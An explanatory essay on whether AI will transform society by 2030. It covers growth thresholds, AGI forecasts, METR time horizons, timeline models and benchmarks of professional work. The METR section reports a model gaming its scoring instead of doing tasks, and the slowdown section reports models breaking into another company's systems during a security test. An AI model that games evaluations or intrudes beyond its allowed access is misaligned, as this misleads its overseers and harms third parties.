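# Whether advances in AI will transform society by 2030

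## The question, and the steps between a capable model and a changed society

Most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) is software built on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and other data and can then write, reason, program and operate other software. They became widely known when the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have released stronger models every few months, and economists, engineers and governments have argued over how soon these will change economic and social life. They often use 2030 as a reference point because current trends in chips and investment could continue until then and governments can plan that far ahead.

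The best models of late 2026 can help prove major mathematical results and complete long programming tasks. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, found with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps are valid. According to test results cited in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), leading models in February could finish, about half the time, programming tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, up from tasks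 that take about 4 minutes two years earlier.

National statistics show little of this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small effects so far on jobs and productivity, and report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has by itself raised American output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the investment is spent on imports. Timing surely explains part of the gap. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, and statistics available in November cannot include what firms will do with a new model next year. Much of the dispute about 2030 is over whether timing explains most of the gap.

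### Capability, adoption and effect

"Will AI transform society by 2030?" contains at least three questions, and people often mistake a confident answer to one for an answer to all of them.

Capability is what an AI model can do when someone tests it, whether or not anybody uses it for that. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They range from progress stalling after 2025 to AI systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work and can do the job of a remote employee. The report called all four plausible in February, but results from the autumn have made the stalling scenario very hard to defend. The most advanced scenario comes close to what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks.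 Definitions vary, and when people expect AGI depends a good deal on whether they mean "most" or "all".

Adoption is the first use of a technology by a person or firm. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy, including the changes in work that make it useful. Diffusion can trail adoption by years. For *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow". A company where one accountant uses AI and a company that has rebuilt its accounts department around it may both answer yes when asked whether they use AI.

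The last question is how this use of AI affects output, work and institutions. It involves the distinction between automation, where AI does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation, where AI helps the worker do it. A program that answers customers' letters by itself automates the task, while one that drafts replies for a clerk to correct augments the clerk. The distinction is less clear for whole jobs, because most jobs combine many tasks, and automating a dull one may make the worker more valuable at the rest.

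The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, treated job losses as part of adoption in its first set of scenarios for 2030. After comments from reviewers, it separated the two so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with what that use does to employment. The new scenarios also illustrate why even a perfect forecast of capability would leave much of the outcome open. Two of them assume the same level of capability, with AI matching most humans at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work, new roles appear and the economy booms. In the other, firms push people out of most tasks, and many lose their jobs while the profits flow largely abroad.

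### From a coding model to a changed software department

The most useful account of the steps between capability and effect comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who adapted it from older research on how innovations spread. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) divides the development of a technology into two stages, invention and product, and its diffusion into two more, early adoption and adaptation.

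Suppose a laboratory trains a model that programs well and publishes its scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. This is the invention, and it has not yet changed how anyone outside the laboratory works. A company then builds a product around the model, such as an editor that can open a firm's existing code, run its tests and undo a bad change. The product has to be dependable enough for daily use, which a high benchmark score does not guarantee.

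Next, programmers in a software department try the editor, mostly individually and on jobs they already had. They learn which tasks to hand over and how to check the results. The department still has the same teams and the same queue for security review. In the fourth stage, the department itself changes. Managers move people from writing code to specifying and checking it. They hire a different mix of staff, decide who is responsible for faults in code that no person wrote, and start projects they would once have turned down as too expensive. Their customers must then adopt the new software, and the sequence starts again for them.

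Each stage has its own evidence and its own brakes. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation, lists them roughly as follows.

| Stage | What measures it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Product | Experiments on how much AI helps people at work | The gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably |
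| Early adoption | Surveys of use | Learning curves, concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

People often mistake evidence about one stage for evidence about another. A company can now release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, "deployment is not diffusion". They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. That figure is from 2025 and habits have since changed, but the distinction still holds. Later stages also affect earlier ones to some extent. Developers learn from use what to fix, so slow adoption can slow invention too.

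A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose a new software feature takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent deciding what to build, reviewing it, trying it on customers and getting approval. A model that writes code ten times faster would cut the total to 64 days, and one that writes it instantly would cut it to 60. To go any faster, the firm would have to shorten the other steps. Research has bottlenecks too. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises work by the economist Ben Jones, who finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation even if intelligence were unlimited.

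Researchers disagree about how long the later stages take. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the limits on speed lie mostly in organisations and law rather than in the AI systems, so a more capable model would not remove them. Bengio and colleagues also report the opposing view, that uptake could speed up once firms see concrete gains and competitors pulling ahead. The division into stages may not hold either, because a model good enough to build the product, train the staff and redesign the workflow would do the work of stages two to four itself, though it still could not sign the contract or change the law.

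### What would count as transformative

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed, gave the phrase "transformative AI" its best-known definition in 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser repeats that definition as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He adds that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, which is unsurprising because people often use "transform" for much smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) therefore distinguish levels of transformation, and point out that many changes people call transformative, including some on the scale of electricity, fall well short of an industrial revolution.

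Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI appears to have all three traits. That makes large and lasting effects on productivity likely, but it does not show when they will occur or make AI transformative in Open Philanthropy's sense.

Economists prefer a threshold they can measure, and the usual choice is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP is what remains of growth after subtracting the contributions of more machines and more work:

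TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose that in one year output grows by 2.4 percent, the capital stock by 3 percent and hours worked by 0.6 percent, and that capital earns a third of all income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for 0.4. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* defines AI as transformative if it raises TFP growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. In the example, that would mean TFP growth of 3 to 5 percent and output growth of 4.4 to 6.4 percent, or rather more once investment responded.

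The standard for transformative change here is stricter, at sustained economic growth of 10 percent a year or more. Some writers use a still higher bar, "explosive growth", which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* gives as 30 percent a year for the whole world. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on the subject, names China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as precedents for double-digit growth, but these were poorer economies catching up by adopting techniques that existed elsewhere. No economy already at the technological frontier has sustained such a pace. Britain in the Industrial Revolution grew by perhaps 1 or 2 percent a year, and changed the world because that growth lasted for generations. A change of that size by 2030 would have to happen in a few years instead.

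Annual growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because growth compounds. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent. Income that grows at an annual rate *g* increases by a factor of (1 + *g*)ⁿ over *n* years, which gives the following multiples of today's income.

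| Annual growth | After 4 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 1.20 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 1.75 | 8.1 |
| 16.6% | 1.85 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.86 | 51 |

If the American economy keeps growing at roughly its recent rate of 2 percent a year, it will be 8 percent larger at the end of 2030 than at the end of 2026. At 15 percent a year, it would be 75 percent larger. But growth is very unlikely to jump to 15 percent immediately. If it rose through 2, 5, 10 and 15 percent in successive years, the economy would grow only about 35 percent over the four years, even though a transformation was plainly under way. "By 2030" can therefore mean that the transformation has happened or that it has visibly begun, and the second is much easier to satisfy.

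### What output figures leave out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what an economy produces, and it misses some of what AI changes. It counts free services at a price of zero, and falling prices hide a good deal more. *Import AI 459*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, quotes an estimate that the American AI economy was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing, after adjustment for quality, by some 2,600 percent a year. Spending can stay flat despite such growth if prices fall fast enough. Growth of 2,600 percent is a 27-fold rise, and customers who use 27 times as much at a twenty-seventh of the price spend the same as before. Statisticians also weight goods by what people spend on them, so whatever AI makes very cheap soon counts for little in the growth rate, and the things it has not affected count for more.

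Other changes hardly pass through a market. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis added little more to GDP than the salaries and computing time that went into it. A wave of AI-assisted break-ins to computer networks could even raise measured output for a while, because repairs count as production. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention that mass surveillance could irreversibly change the power of authoritarian governments to suppress dissent, a change that growth rates would not measure.

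Growth of 10 percent would thus be strong evidence of a transformation, but ordinary growth would not rule one out. Since people can defend any failed prediction by saying that GDP doesn't capture the transformation, someone who claims that AI has transformed medicine or security without changing output should be able to point to something else that changed, such as more patients cured or more networks breached.

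### Three positions

Some people expect unprecedented economic growth soon. Moll and Imas, who disagree with them, collect examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner writes of 30 percent or more within the coming decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Not all of these dates fall before 2030, but they all believe that once AI can do most of the work people do, including research, the economy's growth will no longer be limited by how fast people can work.

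Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to have profound effects but to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Many readers have taken them for sceptics because they call AI "normal technology". They say explicitly that the later stages of diffusion would stay slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. Some economists expect smaller gains over the next few years than almost anyone else. Daron Acemoglu, for example, estimates about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year (cited in Harford, 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*).

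Moll and Imas themselves hold the third position, that the effects will be large but within historical experience. They accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening and that double-digit growth is consistent with standard growth theory. But they think such growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5 percent a more reasonable baseline, with enormous uncertainty around it. The United States last sustained roughly that pace in the 1960s. They have also bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win that bet even if their baseline were badly wrong, for example if growth reached 12 percent a year.

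## Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities

Moll and Imas's bet on American growth runs until 2033. The heads of the leading AI laboratories expect AI to match human abilities well before then, and one thinks it already does.

### What laboratory leaders say

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that this was Brockman's personal view and that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Brockman has a case by that standard, since Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult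 mathematics problems, according to the newsletter Latent Space. But OpenAI's 2018 charter has a stricter test, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and nobody has shown that Astra passes it.

Brockman conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". The term once had legal consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but it no longer does, and Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which seems about right for this use of it.

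Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he estimated that it was two to three years away, which means between late 2028 and late 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) reports that his estimate earlier in the year was three to five years, but adds that news outlets disagree about the earlier figures. He has also proposed a test in which a model is trained only on what people knew by 1911, to see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. *From "three to five years" to "two to three years"*, from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), reports that he said in June that AGI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. His estimate of when AGI will arrive does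 not support this claim about its effect on society.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center". His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes this as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. In an interview early in 2026, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he expected this within a few years. Kanchwala also mentions that at Davos in January 2025, Amodei predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, which means between January 2027 and January 2028.

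Brockman and Hassabis spoke about seven weeks apart and had similar technology to judge from, but their dates differ by two years or more. Most of that difference must come from how they define matching human abilities. All three men also sell AI and gain when investors expect a lot of it. But they have seen models that outsiders have not, so it would be a mistake to ignore their forecasts.

### METR's time horizon

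The best-known independent measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A task that takes an expert two hours counts as a two-hour task, however quickly or slowly the AI does it. METR then runs each model on the tasks and notes how often it succeeds. Models do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

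P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a human expert needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly a half. This 50 percent point, *h*, is the model's time horizon.

If a model has a two-hour horizon and *b* is 0.88, it completes 90 percent of ten-minute tasks but only 23 percent of eight-hour ones. It succeeds at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes or less. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work unsupervised for two hours, as is often assumed.

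In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of about 197 days since 2019, about 131 days since 2023 and about 89 days since 2024. The differences between these rates compound over time. The last column below starts from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
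|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 3 working years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 80 working years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | over 7,000 working years |

A 3-year task is a large project for one person. It is hard to say what a 7,000-year task would be, or how anyone could measure the time a human would take to do it. The trend is good evidence that capability has grown quickly, but it isn't a reliable guide to what AI will be able to do in 2030.

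METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, the data can hardly distinguish a horizon of 30 hours from one of 300. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours. Weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that the guess was much too low, but doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

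By June the problem was worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR estimated its time horizon at either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those attempts were scored. Because one scoring decision can change the result by a factor of 25, the measure can't support a forecast to the nearest year.

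*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgment. In one, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

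Real work is less tidy than the tasks in these tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on the tasks AI completes inside their own companies, both at 80 percent success. The projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is one commentator's calculation, and it converts scores on other benchmarks into METR horizons, which adds error. But even if the true ratio were 10, the horizon would badly overstate the length of the tasks AI can complete in ordinary office work.

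### A worked forecast

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group used to forecast from METR's horizon, but no one knows how long a horizon an AI needs before it can replace programmers. Little evidence constrains the estimates. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one (at 80 percent success) because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

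Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers at AI companies. They forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which they define as an AI that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using for coding.

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is uplift minus 1. The method assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is *U* now, the target is *T* and each doubling takes *D* months, then

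months to wait = *D* × log₂((*T* − 1) / (*U* − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the target at 20x. The doubling time applies to uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. Uplift would therefore reach 20x in about 21 months, in the spring of 2028.

The inputs are debatable. In April, Anthropic's staff gave estimates that averaged 4x, while METR's trials had found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Kokotajlo's values.

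| Input changed | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 8.9 | May 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | Early 2030 |
| Target 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |

An error in today's uplift matters less than an error in the doubling time. Overestimating uplift minus 1 by a factor of two makes the forecast only one doubling, or five months, too early, while an error in the doubling time affects every doubling in the wait. The doubling time also has the least evidence behind it. Kokotajlo based his figure on a few surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed, and adjusted it towards the slower impressions of researchers he respects.

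The group's full model lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more of the coding, and it can also forecast from METR's horizon or from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three approaches gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favored what it already believed.

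These dates also assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government or company deliberately slows down, so strictly speaking they are the earliest plausible dates. Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who used the same model, each moved its forecasts later to allow for unforeseen mistakes and obstacles.

### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027* depicts an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI speeds up AI research and the improved AI speeds it up again. Kokotajlo's median date for this had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. By the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in late 2029 and Lifland expected one in early 2032. A few months later, after Opus 4.6 and METR's faster trend, they had moved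 their forecasts up to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August the authors also graded *AI 2027* against events and concluded that progress was roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, depending on which predictions are counted and how they are averaged. Uplift, or how much AI helps programmers, was well behind the other measures, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of its starting level. The prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026 looks clearly wrong. The authors were grading their own work, though they seem to have been fairly strict.

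On November 5, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. After 11 weeks of work, METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much earlier. They all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company with such an AI would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

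The revision depends heavily on METR's estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything between 1.1x and 2.9x, and that including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't rework the estimate. Lifland and colleagues take the AI-driven part of the acceleration to be 1.7x. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November, so either the speed-up came sooner than the model predicted or the 1.7x is too high. A speed-up of 1.4x would have been much less surprising.

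Simpler calculations in the same update, which mostly extend recent trends in a straight line or at a constant growth rate, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several use the same few months of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

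Nearly every forecaster named here moved to earlier dates during 2026 in response to real events, so the direction of the evidence is clear enough. The exact years are much less reliable. Around the start of 2026, Lifland expected automated coding in 2032, but by November he expected the automation of AI research, which is harder, in 2027. Given a change that large in less than a year, the latest date isn't settled either.

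### Extrapolating computing power, and writing scenarios

*What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), written for Google DeepMind by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, examines what would happen if the computing power used to train AI models kept growing as it has. By 2030, the largest training run would take about 10²⁹ operations, thousands of times as many as for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. It would need several gigawatts of electricity (a large nuclear reactor supplies about one) and computers costing more than $100 billion. Epoch thought this would be difficult and expensive but found no limit likely to stop it before 2030.

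Epoch then extended the trends in benchmark scores. It expected that by 2030 AI would write complex scientific software from a plain-language description and help mathematicians turn a proof sketch into a formal proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, four years before that date, went well beyond formalizing a sketch. Epoch's estimates of the inputs may still turn out right, but its expectations for mathematics were much too cautious.

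The OECD and the British government wrote scenarios instead of giving a date. The OECD has four scenarios, one in which progress stalls, one in which it slows, one in which it continues much as before, and a most advanced one. Planners can use them to check whether a school curriculum or a pension system would cope with each. The scenarios don't help much in deciding which one to expect, though recent results count against both the stalling and slowing scenarios.

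In this group, only the Government Office for Science's five scenarios deal directly with effects on society, and those effects are assumptions. The dates and measurements from Brockman, Hassabis, METR, Epoch and the AI Futures Project cover only AI capability.

### What could slow capability

Chips and electricity are the most obvious physical limits. In April 2026 Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck on the way to AGI. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site in Texas to train Astra, in its largest training run so far. Epoch's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* found that power and chip manufacturing were the tightest constraints. Chip factories and power lines take years to build, so raising more money in 2028 would not be enough to end a shortage that year.

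Data is a less definite limit. Developers have used much of the good text that people have written, and now rely more on text that models generate and on practice problems. Practice works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder where success is hard to define or takes months to show, as when a scientist chooses what to study next. A shortage of suitable data might therefore leave AI very good at some tasks and mediocre at others, roughly the pattern in METR's November results.

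Money could run short sooner. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years and passed $10 billion a year early in 2026. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion a year by early 2030, nearly as much as the whole world now produces. So growth has to slow, and Lifland and colleagues assumed in August that it had already fallen to five to seven times a year. Investors can cover the shortfall as long as they expect large profits later. If they lost confidence, the enormous training runs in Epoch's projection would be among the first things cut.

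Companies can also slow down on purpose, and in 2026 some did. OpenAI paused training after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed a training run. The company had put off pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay was for better security and alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend) and that no incident had prompted it.

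Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers have kept working in the meantime, with the help of the models they already have. Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

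Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. All the estimates below come from the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
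|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

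Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results. The delay is longer than the wait because slower research in one round also postpones the next, but it stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures are rough at best, because METR's assessment had just shown that the forecasting model's prediction was far off.

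Even a one-year delay would only move a forecast of 2027 to 2028. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. A slowdown that long could push these milestones beyond 2030, but no government has committed to one.

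## Tests of AI on complete pieces of professional work

Most of the evidence behind these forecasts comes from programming, mathematics and AI research, where people or computers can check an answer fairly easily. Professional work is usually less clear-cut. An architect or accountant has to work out what the client wants, find the right files, use several programs and deliver something the client will pay for. Since late 2025, several groups have tested AI on complete pieces of such work. The best scores range from about 16 to 75 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in test design.

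### Why a high score need not mean useful work

AI developers want tests they can run often and score automatically, so they favour tasks with clear right answers. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho calls this searching under the streetlight, because people track progress mainly on what is easy to measure. Test questions also tend to include everything needed to answer them, whereas in an office, finding out which of three price lists is current may be the hardest part of preparing a quotation.

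Developers can also train a model towards a particular test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows signs of this. Mercor, a company that builds tests with professionals, added new questions to BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scores 89 percent on the public version and 63 percent on the extended version, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 89 to 61 percent. The new questions may be harder, which could explain some of the drop. On a chart-reading test that Mercor extended in the same way, GPT-6 Astra lost only 11 points.

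Small error rates can add up over a long job. Suppose an AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it will get every step right about 60 percent of the time in a ten-step job (0.95¹⁰) and about 8 percent of the time in a 50-step job.

| Success at each step | All of 10 steps right | All of 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
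| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If the AI or a colleague catches and corrects half of the errors at each step, the 60 percent rises to 78 percent. But checking takes time, and someone who can't tell in advance which jobs have gone wrong has to check all of them.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the best-known test of this kind from real freelance projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After checking these and adding some projects from elsewhere, they kept 240. Each consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished product. The work includes animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs, music and web games. The median project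 took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

An AI agent, meaning a model that can carry out many steps by itself with software tools, gets the brief and the files and works alone. Three people then compare its product with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. A second freelancer given the same brief would not always match the first, so humans would probably score somewhat below 100 percent on this measure.

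The evaluators agreed with each other 94 percent of the time. Almost everything failed, so chance alone would produce a similar rate. Two people who each accepted 2.5 percent of the projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's products become more complex.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5 percent. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent. The projects Manus completed were cheap, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991. The evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI work they examined, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted or unusable files in 18 percent. Some agents delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes, or drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for interactive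 charts.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best rate, 16.1 percent (Import AI, 2026). Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. The Fable 5 figure was provisional because the evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8 percent, which matches 38 successes out of 240, so the unfinished projects make little difference.

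A bigger complication is that the agents were given more time and better tools as the models improved. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). In July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The Center for AI Safety set these limits high enough for most projects to finish, so Fable 5's larger budget did not necessarily buy three times as much work. The center has not yet studied how much the score depends on spending. Better conditions clearly weren't enough by themselves, since Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more software than the first agents and still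 scored only about 4 percent.

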